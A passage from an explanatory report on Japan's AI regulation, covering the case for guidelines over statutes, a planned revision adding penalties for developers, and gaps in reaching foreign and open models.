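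Defenders of the Japanese approach can argue that guidelines are quicker to change than statutes, which matters when models improve every few months. They can also argue that companies may speak more freely to an adviser than to an enforcer, but the refusals under Article 16 are evidence against this. The argument about speed is stronger. Japan passed a weak law while Canada's stronger bill was lapsing and Britain was still promising a consultation. When Mythos and the cyberattacks changed Japanese ministers' minds, they already had a headquarters under the Prime Minister, a review clause and an Act to amend, whereas ministers in London would have to start with a new bill.

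Critics mainly complain that Japan had no way to compel a foreign developer, which was true throughout the period and is still true on 5 December 2026. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that the strategy panel outlined the draft bill on 27 November and that ministers wanted to finalise it early. Faisal expects the bill in the Diet session that opens in January 2027.

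Even with the bill in force, some developers would be hard to regulate. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Tokyo, but officials could do little against a company that puts an open model online from abroad. The rules would also not cover a model reserved for American customers, such as Mythos 5.1.

Officials have yet to decide how capable a model must be before the duties apply. A high threshold would cover the American laboratories but not, for now, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions. If Japan succeeds in becoming the third AI power, its own companies will reach the threshold too. The economy ministry, which oversees J-AISI's host agency, will then be responsible for both the companies' growth and the body that assesses them.
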